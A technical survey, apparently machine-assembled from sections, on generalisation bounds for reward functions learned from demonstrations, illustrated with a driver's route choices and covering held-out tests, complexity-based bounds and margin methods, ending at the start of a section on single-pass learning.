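# Generalisation guarantees for reward functions learned from demonstrations

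## What is learned from demonstrations and what a guarantee says

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to better behaviour, from records of how someone behaved. Rudolf Kálmán posed an early version of the problem in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control, and researchers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres and to predict taxi routes. Inverse optimisation, a related field in operations research, infers the objective of an optimisation problem from observed solutions. In both fields, a learner sees the situations a demonstrator faced and the choices the demonstrator made, but never the scores behind them, and looks for a reward function that accounts for those choices.

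A reward function is usually learned for use in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give as a main attraction of the method that a reward often remains usable after a small change in the environment, where a copied policy would fail. However, a reward may fit every demonstrated choice and still predict new ones badly. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that limits the error in those predictions.

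### From choices to weights

Consider a driver who makes many trips and picks a route for each. A feature map φ turns every available route into d = 10 numbers, such as minutes, kilometres, tolls and traffic lights. The log holds n = 500 trips. One demonstration is one trip: the context x (origin, destination, traffic at the time) together with the route y that the driver took. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features,

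r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y), or θ·φ(x, y) for short,

so learning the reward means finding ten weights θ. Many papers work with costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed. "Linear" refers only to the weights. The features themselves can be squares or products, and Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, who also use experienced drivers as their example, rewrite a general quadratic cost in this form.

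Comparing each chosen route with the routes the driver passed over narrows down the weights. Suppose only minutes and tolls matter. On Monday the driver takes a free route of 30 minutes instead of paying a $4 toll to cut the trip to 20. Ten minutes are therefore worth at most $4 to this driver, so a dollar is worth at least 2.5 minutes. On Tuesday the driver pays $3 to save 15 minutes, so a dollar is worth at most 5 minutes. Both choices are optimal under any pair of weights that makes a dollar worth between 2.5 and 5 minutes.

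With ten features the reasoning is the same. For every alternative y′ in the context x, the demonstration (x, y) gives one inequality,

θ·φ(x, y) ≥ θ·φ(x, y′).

A reward that satisfies all these inequalities for all 500 trips is called consistent. Each inequality cuts the space of weights in half with a plane through the origin, so the consistent weights form a cone. More trips narrow the cone or leave it unchanged, but rarely shrink it to a single direction. Learning methods differ in which weights in the cone they return. If the driver sometimes errs, the cone may contain no useful weights, and the learner minimises some measure of misfit instead.

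### Trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats a route as a sequence of turns. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action in the current state, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns each state an action, or probabilities over actions. The horizon H is the number of steps. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the average total discounted reward it collects.

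With a linear reward the weights come out of the sum. A trajectory (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), … earns

Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ) = θ·(Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)),

where the bracket on the right is a list of d discounted feature totals. If actions have certain outcomes, a trajectory is therefore just one option in a very large menu, and the inequalities above apply unchanged. If chance plays a part, the demonstrator chooses a policy and luck settles which trajectory appears in the record. The learner then compares policies by their feature expectations, the average total of each feature along the trajectories that a policy produces. The value of a policy is θ times its feature expectations, and the average over the recorded trajectories estimates the demonstrator's.

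*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a real version of the driver example, with a reward learned from about 110 million recorded trips. The road network has about 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto the next segment. On held-out drives from different dates from the training trips, the best route under the learned reward matched the traveller's route exactly about 50% of the time, compared with 39% for the fastest route.

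### Ways to count an error

That 50% is one of several measures of error, and published guarantees differ in which one they bound. θ denotes the learned weights and θ₀ the true ones.

- The mismatch is the probability, in a new context, that the option the learner picks as best under θ differs from the demonstrated one: P(ŷ(x) ≠ y), where ŷ(x) is the learner's pick.
- A weaker version, set-level mismatch, is P(y ∉ Y(x)), where Y(x) is the set of all options that tie for best under θ. It counts an error only when the demonstrated option is not even among the ties.
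- The suboptimality loss is how much better, under the learned reward, the best available option scores than the demonstrated one: max θ·φ(x, y′) − θ·φ(x, y), with the maximum over all options y′.
- The negative log-likelihood is −ln p(y given x). It requires a model of random choice, usually the Boltzmann-rational one, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)/T) for a temperature T.
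- Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward: θ₀·φ(x, y₀) − θ₀·φ(x, ŷ(x)), where y₀ is the best option under θ₀.

One trip shows how far these can diverge. The driver chooses route A over B and C. The learned reward scores A, B and C at 4.0, 4.5 and 1.0, while their true scores are 6.0, 5.2 and 2.0. The temperature is 1.

| Loss | Value on this trip | Requires the true reward |
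|---|---|---|
| Mismatch (either version) | 1, since B scores best | no |
| Suboptimality loss | 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5 | no |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.99 (route A has probability 0.37) | no |
| Regret | 6.0 − 5.2 = 0.8 | yes |

A reward can have zero set-level mismatch and still fail to predict which action the expert takes. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the options are the points of a square and the expert always picks a corner on the right-hand edge, the upper or the lower one depending on the context. A reward that counts only how far right a point lies makes the whole edge optimal. The expert's corner is always on that edge, so the set-level mismatch is zero, but the reward cannot distinguish the upper corner from the lower. Below, mismatch without a qualifier means the stricter, action-level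 kind.

Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, introduced the suboptimality loss because mismatch, which jumps between 0 and 1 as the weights change, is hard to minimise. The suboptimality loss is convex in the weights of a linear reward, so standard solvers can find its minimum as long as they can optimise over the available options. It is zero exactly when the demonstrated option is optimal. They compare it to the hinge loss, which classification methods minimise in place of the error count. Its drawback is that when two routes nearly tie, the loss can be tiny on every trip even though the learner picks the wrong route half the time.

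Likelihood is the usual training objective in inverse reinforcement learning. It is the objective in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the most popular formulation at the time. Likelihood and mismatch can rank rewards differently. In the Google experiments on nine cities, one method matched 49.0% of drives when it learned a separate weight for every road segment and 46.2% when it used a neural network. The negative log-likelihoods were 26.8 and 3.6, so the first reward matched more drives but did much worse on likelihood. This can happen because a few trips with almost no probability under a model can dominate its average negative log-likelihood.

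Users of the reward normally care about regret, but it is the only quantity in the table that cannot be computed from any set of demonstrations, because the learner does not know θ₀. Arora and Doshi recommend the equivalent measure for policies, which is the difference in value under the true reward between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one. They concede that it can be used only in tests where the true reward is known. In practice, these are synthetic experiments. A bound on regret therefore has to be derived from a bound on something measurable, plus further assumptions.

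### Rescaled and constant rewards

Monday's and Tuesday's trips determined the ratio of two weights but not their size. In general, multiplying θ by any positive number, or adding the same amount to the score of every option in a context, preserves the ranking of the options and therefore the choices. If θ = 0, every route scores the same, so every route is optimal and the zero reward is consistent with any log.

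A guarantee on the suboptimality loss is useless unless the learner fixes the scale of θ. Halving the weights halves the loss on every trip, past and future, so a learner could promise an expected loss below 0.001 by shrinking θ, without learning anything. The usual remedy is to require ‖θ‖ = 1, meaning that the squares of the weights sum to one. As Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out, this excludes the zero vector and gives up no behaviour, because any non-zero θ can be rescaled to length one without changing a choice. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, also describes a relative version of the loss, the ratio of the demonstrated score to the best score. Rescaling θ doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant to the scores does.

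A normalised reward can still be constant. Suppose one of the ten features is the hour of departure, which is the same for all routes of a trip. A weight vector with 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest has length one but ranks all routes equally. The features have to vary between the options, so a careful modeller drops those that do not.

Multiplying the weights θ by a positive constant leaves the mismatch unchanged but changes the likelihood. Doubling θ has the same effect as halving the temperature T, so a learner who fixes T can estimate the size of the weights from how erratic the choices are. If the driver never errs, that estimate grows without bound, because when some reward ranks every demonstrated route strictly above its rivals, scaling up its weights always raises the likelihood. In sequential problems, rewards of quite different shape can also lead to the same behaviour.

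### Reading a guarantee

Under a typical guarantee, the expected loss of the learned reward is at most its empirical loss plus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample.

The learner can compute the empirical loss, which is the average over the 500 recorded trips. The quantity of interest is the expected loss, the average over new trips from the same source, which has to be inferred because the learner cannot compute it. Because the expected loss is an average, it can be small even if errors are large in rare contexts. For example, if airport trips make up 2% of the driver's work, a reward that picks the wrong route on every airport trip can still have a mismatch of only 2%.

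The probability 1 − δ refers to the collection of the data. If many learners applied the same method, each to a separate log of 500 trips by the same driver, then with δ = 0.05 the bound would be false for at most one learner in twenty, because those learners' logs happened to be unrepresentative. It is impossible to tell from a log alone whether it is one of these. The guarantee doesn't mean that a particular learned reward is 95% likely to be good, which would require a prior belief about rewards.

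The size of the error, ε, depends on n, on δ and on the set of reward functions the learner chose from. For linear rewards, that set is often described by d. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) cites a bound by Kitaoka (2025) of order √(d/n) on the expected suboptimality loss, and Fatemi and colleagues prove a bound of order d/n on mismatch. For the driver, with d = 10 and n = 500, these are 0.14 and 0.02, before constants and the term for δ. Both results assume that the demonstrator always chooses optimally.

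The guarantee does not ensure that its right-hand side is small. If no weighting of the ten features reproduces the driver's habits, the empirical loss is high and the guarantee is true but unhelpful. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) notes that this framework cannot be used to determine whether learning will succeed on a given problem. It only bounds the gap between the loss on the sample and future loss.

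### The assumption of independence

Recorded demonstrations are informative about new ones because we assume that all of them come independently from the same distribution. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption behind his bounds. In his example of predicting rain from daily observations, he finds independence imperfect but reasonable for days that are far apart.

The driver's log can violate the independence assumption because trips may depend on each other. For example, three weeks of roadworks can push sixty consecutive choices in the same direction, and the log then holds less information than 500 independent trips would. For the same reason, n counts trips rather than turns. A log of 500 trips may contain 20,000 turns, but the turns within a trip share an origin, a destination and traffic conditions.

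The new trips may also come from a different region. The Google study trained a separate reward for each region and found that the rewards were less accurate outside their own regions. A bound computed from trips in Cologne does not apply to trips in Cairo, however many trips were used to compute it. Similarly, a learner that chooses which contexts to ask about next no longer has a random sample of contexts.

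Some theorems assume no distribution over contexts. *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) allows the next context to be anything, with the features scaled so that regret is at most 1. The best worst-case regret a learner can then guarantee is the sine of the angle between the axis and the edge of the narrowest round cone that contains all weights consistent with the demonstrations. Beyond a right angle it is 1, which is no guarantee. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula. Five hundred repetitions of the same commute leave the cone as wide as one does, so the worst-case regret does not change. Under the independence assumption, the same 500 repetitions strengthen the guarantee, because they indicate that nearly all future trips will be that commute too.

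### Why the training loss is too low

The empirical loss on the 500 trips underestimates the learned reward's expected loss on average, because the learner picked the reward to fit those trips. The empirical loss would be a sound estimate for a reward fixed in advance.

An unrestricted reward class includes a reward that is 1 for the recorded route in each recorded context and 0 for everything else. This reward has zero empirical mismatch, but it gives every route the same reward in any new context.

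Restricted classes have a milder form of the same problem. A reward with a true mismatch of 2% has a 0.98⁵⁰⁰ chance, about 1 in 24,000, of making no error on 500 independent trips, so a perfect record would be strong evidence in its favour if it were the only candidate. But among a million candidates that are all this bad, we would expect about 41 to have a perfect record by luck. A learner who searches the million for a perfect fit will find one, and its perfect record is then no evidence that it is a good reward.

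### A held-out test

The simplest guarantee avoids the bias by keeping some demonstrations away from the learner. Set aside m = 100 of the 500 trips at random, learn the weights from the other 400, and count mismatches on the 100. Since the learner committed to the reward without seeing these trips, each is like a toss of a coin whose bias is the true mismatch. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, then gives with probability at least 1 − δ

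mismatch ≤ (share of errors among the m trips) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

With δ = 0.05 and m = 100, the last term is √(3.00/200), or about 0.12. The limit is tighter if the learned reward gets none of the 100 trips wrong. A reward with true mismatch p gets all m trips right with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−pm). This upper bound falls below δ once p exceeds ln(1/δ)/m. For the driver that is 3.00/100, so a test with no errors limits the mismatch to about 0.03. For cases in between, Langford recommends computing the binomial probabilities exactly. Five errors in 100 give a limit of 0.17 by Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.10 by the exact method.

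The argument uses no property of the reward class, so it applies equally to a reward with ten weights and to the largest Google model, which has 360 million parameters. For a test set of Google's size, about 10 million trips, Hoeffding's term would be 0.0004 if the trips were independent. Sampling error does not explain the failure to match half of all drives in Google's test.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to other bounded losses. For a suboptimality loss that never exceeds B, the term becomes 0.12 × B. If ‖θ‖ = 1, a valid B is the largest distance between the feature vectors of two routes for the same trip. The negative log-likelihood has no natural upper bound, so the inequality applies only if the loss is capped.

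Withholding 100 trips for the test leaves the learner 400 instead of 500. Halving the 0.12 term would take four times as many test trips, which would leave only 100 for learning. If the learner passes the test and then refits the weights on all 500 trips, the result is a new reward, probably a better one, that the certificate doesn't cover. Withholding trips does little harm with ten features and hundreds of trips, but it can do a lot when demonstrations are scarce. Langford mentions natural problems in which training on the withheld examples would have reduced the learner's true error from 0.5 to 0. Bounds computed on the training demonstrations avoid this loss of data, but they have to allow for the learner's search through the candidates, and Langford found most of them too loose to give useful numbers on real problems.

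## Bounds from the size of the reward class

A learner who trains on all 500 trips needs a uniform bound, meaning one that covers every reward the search could have returned. If the expected loss of every candidate exceeds its empirical loss by at most ε, the same holds for whichever candidate the learner picks, no matter how the data influenced the choice. The size of ε depends on how many different rewards the class contains.

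### A finite list of candidates

For one reward fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than ε to exp(−2nε²). The union bound extends this to a list of K rewards. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any of the K gaps exceeds ε is at most K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

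ε = √((ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.055 for a single reward and 0.13 for a million. It grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on K only through ln K. If one of the million matches every trip in the log, the same argument with (1 − p)ⁿ in place of Hoeffding's inequality limits its mismatch to (ln K + ln(1/δ))/n, or 0.034.

The learner may also divide δ unequally among the rewards. Before seeing the log, it gives each reward r a share P(r), with shares that sum to at most 1, and lets the bound for r fail with probability δP(r). Then ln(1/P(r)) replaces ln K in the bound for r, so rewards with larger shares get tighter bounds.

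### From a list to all weight vectors

The union bound gives no guarantee when applied directly to all linear rewards, because there are infinitely many of them. It is also looser than necessary, because it counts two almost identical rewards as separate risks even though they fail on almost the same logs. With the suboptimality loss, a learner can instead check a finite grid of weights and extend the guarantee at each grid point to nearby weights.

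This works because the loss changes little when the weights change little. On one trip, the loss is the largest value of θ·(φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y)) over all routes y′. Let B again be the largest distance between the feature vectors of two routes for the same trip. Moving from θ to θ′ changes each of these products by at most B‖θ − θ′‖, and a maximum cannot move further than the term that moves most. Hence

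|loss(θ) − loss(θ′)| ≤ B‖θ − θ′‖

on every trip, and therefore also on average. This is called a Lipschitz property. It helps with computation too: *Exact Solution to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization of MILPs in Finite Time* (2024) relies on it, together with convexity, to minimise the loss by gradient steps. Each step depends on the average feature difference between the currently best routes and the recorded ones.

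Now choose a grid such that every weight vector of length at most 1 lies within a distance r of some grid point. The smallest possible number of points is the covering number, and (1 + 2/r)ᵈ points are always enough. Going from θ to its nearest grid point changes the expected loss by at most Br and the empirical loss by at most Br. The union bound over the grid then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all weights at once,

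expected loss ≤ empirical loss + 2Br + B√((d ln(1 + 2/r) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

For the driver, r = 0.01 is close to the best choice. The grid has about 10²³ points, but the logarithm of that number is only 53, and the two added terms total 0.26B. A coarser grid with r = 0.1 would give 0.38B. The held-out test on 100 trips had a term of 0.12B, so this bound is about twice as loose, but it needs no held-out data.

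A single grid leaves a factor of about √(ln n) in the rate. Chaining, which goes back to Richard Dudley's work in 1967, removes this factor by using a sequence of grids, each twice as fine as the last. Finer grids have more points, but the steps between neighbouring grids are shorter, so the losses at the two ends of a step differ less and the average difference fluctuates less. Summing over all the grids gives a gap of order B√(d/n), or 0.14B for the driver before constants. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of trips needed for the same error, and halving the error quadruples it.

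### Random signs

Rademacher complexity measures the size of a class on the recorded demonstrations themselves. Toss a fair coin for each trip to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the reward whose losses line up best with the signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average result over all tosses:

R̂ = E_σ [ max over rewards of (1/n) Σ σᵢ·lossᵢ ].

A class with a single reward has complexity 0, because its losses are the same however the coins land. If a class can produce any pattern of matches and mismatches on the log, its complexity for the mismatch loss is 1/2.

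The signs come from comparing the log with an imaginary second log from the same source. Swapping a trip between the two logs is as likely to widen the gap between their average losses as to narrow it, so the gap behaves like a sum with random signs. For losses between 0 and B, the resulting theorem is

expected loss ≤ empirical loss + 2R̂ + 3B√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The bound on the rich class's mismatch is at least 1, so it is uninformative. For the suboptimality loss of linear rewards, chaining shows that R̂ is at most of order B√(d/n), so this route gives the same rate. The last term alone is 0.18B for the driver. *Inverse Optimization* reports an earlier bound on expected loss, which Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis proved in 2015 for conic optimisation problems, a class of convex problems. They used a different loss, but it equals the suboptimality loss for linear problems.

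### A bound for mixed-integer problems

In a mixed-integer problem, some of the decisions must be whole numbers, as in scheduling jobs on a machine. Kitaoka (2025), in *Inverse Mixed-Integer Programming*, proved a √(d/n) bound for such problems when the weights and some of the limits on the available options are unknown. In the driver's case, an unknown limit could be the highest toll the employer will pay. The method first sets each unknown limit as tightly as the observed choices allow, here at the highest toll in the log. It then minimises the suboptimality loss over the remaining options. Tightening the limits removes only unchosen options, so an observed choice that was optimal stays optimal.

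The theorem assumes that every observed choice is exactly optimal under one true set of weights and limits, that the features of the optimal option are unique, and that the weights have length at most 1. Since the demonstrator never errs, the training loss can reach zero, so the bound applies directly to the expected loss. The bound is of order √((d − 1)/n), provided the learned limits leave the same options available as the true ones. If the limits take discrete values, the probability that the learned limits leave different options available shrinks geometrically with n. A joint analysis of weights and limits would have added the number of unknown limits to d.

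Kitaoka's constants are large, at 44 for the chaining step and 3.01 for the covering numbers of a ball. For the driver, 44 × 3.01 × √(9/500) gives a bound of about 18, in units of a typical feature distance between a chosen route and its alternatives. The loss rarely exceeds one such unit, and the bound would fall to one unit only at about 160,000 trips. The single grid above gives a much smaller bound at n = 500, despite its worse rate, partly because it assumes the loss never exceeds B, while Kitaoka's theorem allows occasional large values. Kitaoka's experiments recovered weights that reproduced every observed schedule, in problems with up to 100 decision variables. They provide little evidence about generalisation, since the sample contained every situation in the problem. Kitaoka leaves open whether the rate is the best possible. The faster d/n rate for mismatch needs a different argument.

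### Choosing among reward classes

The bounds so far take the feature map as given. Suppose the driver's modeller adds all squares and pairwise products of the ten features, giving 65 features in total. Ignoring constants, √(d/n) rises from 0.14 to 0.36, so the richer class has to lower the empirical loss by more than 0.22B to improve the guarantee. Structural risk minimisation makes this comparison systematically by choosing the class and reward that minimise the empirical loss plus a penalty for the complexity of the class.

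Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, applied the idea to sequential problems. Their empirical risk is the size of the policy gradient, which is the gradient of a policy's value with respect to its parameters. This gradient is zero if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under a candidate reward, because small changes to the parameters cannot increase the value. The learner fits a policy of an assumed form to the demonstrations, estimates the gradient under the candidate reward from each trajectory, and averages the sizes of these estimates. The gradient is also zero under a constant reward, or under a reward that makes the policy the worst possible, so for linear rewards Qu and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to one. When the policy is stochastic, the average size stays positive even under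 the true reward, because estimates from single trajectories scatter around zero.

The penalty is twice an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of this risk. For linear rewards, the learner can compute it from the demonstrations. The learner adds up the largest sizes of the feature groups at each time step, multiplies by how sensitive the fitted policy is to its parameters, sums over the time steps with discounting, and divides by √n. More features and longer trajectories raise the penalty. Comparing C classes adds only ln(C + 1) inside the square root, again by the union bound.

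In simulation, Qu and colleagues tested five nested classes on a linear system with a quadratic reward, using 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps. The classes ranged from linear terms in the state and action to cubic ones, and the third was the smallest to contain the true reward. Averaged over 50 trials, the empirical risk fell up to the third class and then stayed nearly flat, while the penalty kept rising, so their sum was lowest at the third class. In a few trials, the method picked the first or second class. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because one of the candidates had exactly the right form. With fewer demonstrations, the penalty has more influence, and the method tends to choose simpler classes even when the true reward is more complex.

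### Mismatch as classification

The grid argument fails for mismatch because mismatch can jump between neighbouring weights. However, the rewards can produce only a limited number of pick patterns on a given log.

When each trip has two routes, the weights for which the routes tie form a plane that divides weight space in half. All weights in the same region between these planes produce the same picks. With 500 trips and ten features there are at most about 2 × 10²¹ regions, compared with 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible patterns of picks. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. For linear rewards with two options per context, it is at most d, the number of features. Once the number of cases exceeds the VC dimension, the number of patterns grows only polynomially, and a union bound over patterns becomes useful. Because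 the patterns depend on the log, the proof again needs a second, imaginary log.

Fatemi and colleagues show how to keep the problem binary when there are more than two options. Each reward assigns a context-option pair the label 1 if the option is among the best under that reward, and 0 otherwise. For a consistent reward, standard theory then bounds the set-level mismatch by a constant times (v ln(n/v) + ln(1/δ))/n, where v is the VC dimension of these labellings. They object that v depends on the geometry of the options and may differ from d. The VC dimension also counts every way of labelling pairs 0 or 1, while a demonstration only supplies a 1.

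The Natarajan dimension instead treats each option as a separate class. It is the largest number of contexts in which we can mark two options each so that, for every way of choosing one marked option per context, some reward in the class makes the chosen options optimal. For linear rewards it is also at most d, because choosing between two marked options is the same as the two-route case. Many of the resulting bounds still depend on the number of options, because a trip with κ routes contributes one plane for each pair of routes, about κ²/2 in total, and more planes make more regions.

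*Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, a later paper by Kitaoka, contains an explicit bound of this type. For an optimal demonstrator and any reward under which each demonstrated option in the sample is the only best one, it reads

mismatch ≤ (2/n)(d log₂(2enκ²/d) + log₂(2/δ)),

where e ≈ 2.718 and κ is the largest number of options that a solver could return in one context. For the driver, the limit is 0.42 with two routes per trip and 0.88 with a hundred. With a thousand it exceeds 1, and a city offers far more than a thousand ways between two addresses. If the options are lists of d yes-or-no decisions, κ can reach 2ᵈ, and the bound then contains a term of order d²/n.

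It isn't clear that this dependence on κ is necessary, and Kitaoka lists the role of κ as an open question. Fatemi and colleagues compare their result with a 2014 result by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz for finite option sets, which requires on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε demonstrations for a mismatch of ε. These results cover particular learning methods, whereas Kitaoka's covers every reward that fits the sample in this strict sense.

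### Neural-network rewards

Counting parameters gives no useful bound for large networks. Substituting the 360 million parameters of Google's largest route model for d and its 110 million trips for n gives √(d/n) = 1.8, compared with 0.0004 for the held-out test.

Dividing δ unequally among the rewards can make the bound depend on a reward's compressed size instead of its parameter count. A reward that compresses to C bits gets the share 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P(r)) is about 0.69C. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this method to large models trained on tasks with a reward that a program can check. Its candidates are policies and the reward is given, but the arithmetic is the same for learned rewards. To guarantee a mismatch gap of at most 0.05 from 110 million independent trips, Google's largest model would have to compress to about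 100 kilobytes, or 0.002 bits per parameter. With the driver's 500 trips, the reward would have to compress to about 53 bits to guarantee even a gap of 0.2.

*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) is one of two papers from that year that deal directly with learned neural rewards. It is mainly about whether training finds the best fit. As the network's width tends to infinity, the training objective becomes concave in the reward parameters, so a solution of the training problem is a global optimum for the recorded demonstrations. Extending this result to the true reward requires further assumptions, including that the set of parameters is closed and bounded and that the true reward value is known for some action.

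*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives finite-sample bounds that apply to any architecture. It assumes a maximum-entropy model of choice and uses a normalisation that selects one of the many rewards that fit the behaviour. The method estimates the demonstrator's policy by classification and the long-run value of actions by regression, then calculates the reward from both. The bound on the reward has a separate term for the error of each estimate. Applying it to a large network still requires bounding those two errors, and a bound based on the number of parameters would face the same difficulty.

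## Bounds from the margin between demonstrated and alternative behaviour

Margin bounds depend on how far the driver's chosen routes beat the alternatives, instead of on the number of features, d. If every chosen route wins by a wide gap, even roughly correct weights predict the choices, so the learner needs less information.

### The support vector formulation

For a demonstration (x, y) and an alternative y′, let z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) be the feature difference. Consistent weights θ satisfy θ·z ≥ 0 for every difference in the log. This means that all the differences lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and θ is perpendicular to the plane and points to that side. A support vector machine is a classifier that, when such planes exist, finds the one farthest from the nearest difference.

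That distance is the margin,

μ = min θ·z / ‖θ‖,

with the minimum over all trips and alternatives. Dividing by ‖θ‖ removes the arbitrary scale of the weights. To find the widest margin, the learner can fix the smallest score gap at 1 and look for the shortest weights, so it minimises ‖θ‖² subject to θ·z ≥ 1 for every z. The solution has length 1/μ, so short weights and a wide margin amount to the same thing.

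A wide margin also means a wide cone of consistent weights. Let B again be the length of the longest difference. Changing the weights by a vector e changes θ·z by at most B‖e‖, so if weights of length one have margin μ, all weights within a distance μ/B of them are consistent too. For B = 1 and μ = 0.1, the weights can rotate by almost six degrees in any direction and still be consistent with every recorded trip.

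A trip across a city contributes an enormous number of inequalities. *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs* points out that a subset of polynomial size is enough for a solution of any desired accuracy. A learner can build such a subset by repeatedly adding the inequality that its current weights violate most.

### Why the margin can replace the number of features

The perceptron algorithm shows how a bound can avoid depending on d. The learner starts with weights θ = 0 and goes through the trips in order, predicting each route before seeing the demonstrated one. Whenever it predicts a wrong route ŷ, it adds the difference z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, ŷ) to θ.

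Suppose some weights u of length one have margin μ on all the trips. Each correction raises u·θ by at least μ, so after M mistakes u·θ is at least Mμ. Meanwhile θ grows slowly. The learner picked ŷ because it scored at least as high as y, so θ·z ≤ 0 and

‖θ + z‖² ≤ ‖θ‖² + B².

After M mistakes the length of θ is therefore at most B√M. Since u·θ cannot exceed the length of θ, Mμ ≤ B√M, which gives

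M ≤ (B/μ)².

With B = 1 and μ = 0.1, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, whether the log holds 500 trips or five million. The numbers of features and routes do not appear in the bound because the proof uses only the lengths and inner products of vectors. The ratio of B to μ also limits the leave-one-out error of support vector machines.

The margin bound helps little with the driver's ten features, because it gives 100, which is larger than d = 10 and also larger than the d = 65 that results from including squares and pairwise products. Adding products of three features raises d to 285, and the margin bound is then the smaller number if B/μ is still 10.

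### Maximum margin planning

The perceptron's count treats a route that strays for one block and a route through the wrong half of the city as equally bad. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to teach mobile robots to plan paths, and replaced the count with a planning loss L(y, y′). In its simplest form this is the number of states on the planned path that the teacher did not visit. For the driver these are road segments. The required gap then grows with the loss:

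θ·φ(x, y) ≥ θ·φ(x, y′) + L(y, y′).

A route that misses one of the demonstrated route's 40 segments must score at least 1 less than the demonstrated route, and one that misses all 40 must score at least 40 less.

Often no weights satisfy all these inequalities, and sometimes only very long ones do. The learner therefore gives each trip a slack, the amount by which the trip may miss its inequalities, and pays for it. At the minimum, the slack of trip i equals the largest violation,

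rᵢ(θ) = max [θ·φ(xᵢ, y′) + L(yᵢ, y′)] − θ·φ(xᵢ, yᵢ),

with the maximum over all routes y′. This turns the whole problem into the minimisation of

(1/n) Σ rᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

A larger λ favours a shorter weight vector θ and tolerates more violations. Without the penalty on length, the learner could turn any positive gap into a large one by scaling up θ. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell note in *Learning to Search* that the problem reduces to the ordinary support vector machine when each context has two options and every error has a loss of 1.

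Without the term L, rᵢ would be the suboptimality loss, and θ = 0 would fit perfectly. Adding L means that θ = 0 incurs the largest possible planning loss on every trip, so the learner doesn't need the constraint ‖θ‖ = 1 to rule it out.

The violation is also never smaller than the planning loss that the learned reward actually incurs. Let ŷ be the route the planner picks under θ. The maximum in rᵢ is at least the value for ŷ, so

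rᵢ(θ) ≥ θ·φ(xᵢ, ŷ) − θ·φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + L(yᵢ, ŷ) ≥ L(yᵢ, ŷ),

since ŷ scores at least as high as the demonstrated route. In the earlier example, the driver chose route A, and the learned reward scored A, B and C at 4.0, 4.5 and 1.0. Suppose that B leaves A for 2 segments and C for 8. The scores with the loss added are 4.0, 6.5 and 9.0, so the violation is 5.0. The planner picks B, at a planning loss of 2. The bound holds, but it is loose here because of a route that the planner would never take.

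The objective is convex, with kinks where two routes tie for the maximum. The learner can descend it with subgradients, which are slopes of straight lines that touch the function from below. If y* is the route with the highest loss-augmented score on a trip, one step of size η is

θ ← θ − η[φ(x, y*) − φ(x, y) + λθ].

In the example, y* is C, so the step lowers the weights of features that C has more of than A and raises the others, before the shrinkage from λθ. Because the planning loss is a sum over segments, the learner can find y* by adding 1 to the reward of every segment off the demonstrated route and running its ordinary planner on the altered map. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell describe the alteration as a handicap because it makes the wrong routes look better during training than they are, so the learner has to score the demonstrated route above them by a margin.

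In the 2006 experiments, training on paths that kept to the road produced plans that followed roads in a separate region of the map, and training on paths that suggested a wish to stay hidden produced quite different plans there. The comparison was only visual, and the training used squared slacks, which the guarantee below does not cover. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) isolates the effect of the added loss more cleanly. It compares the margin method with a perceptron whose objective was exactly the suboptimality loss, training on 600 handwriting examples and testing on 5,500 others. The margin method made noticeably fewer errors on the test examples than the perceptron, which overfitted quickly.

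### From a single pass to expected loss

A learner that goes through the log once can run held-out tests without setting any trips aside. Its weights before trip t, θₜ, depend only on the t − 1 earlier trips, so it can test them on trip t before using that trip to improve them.

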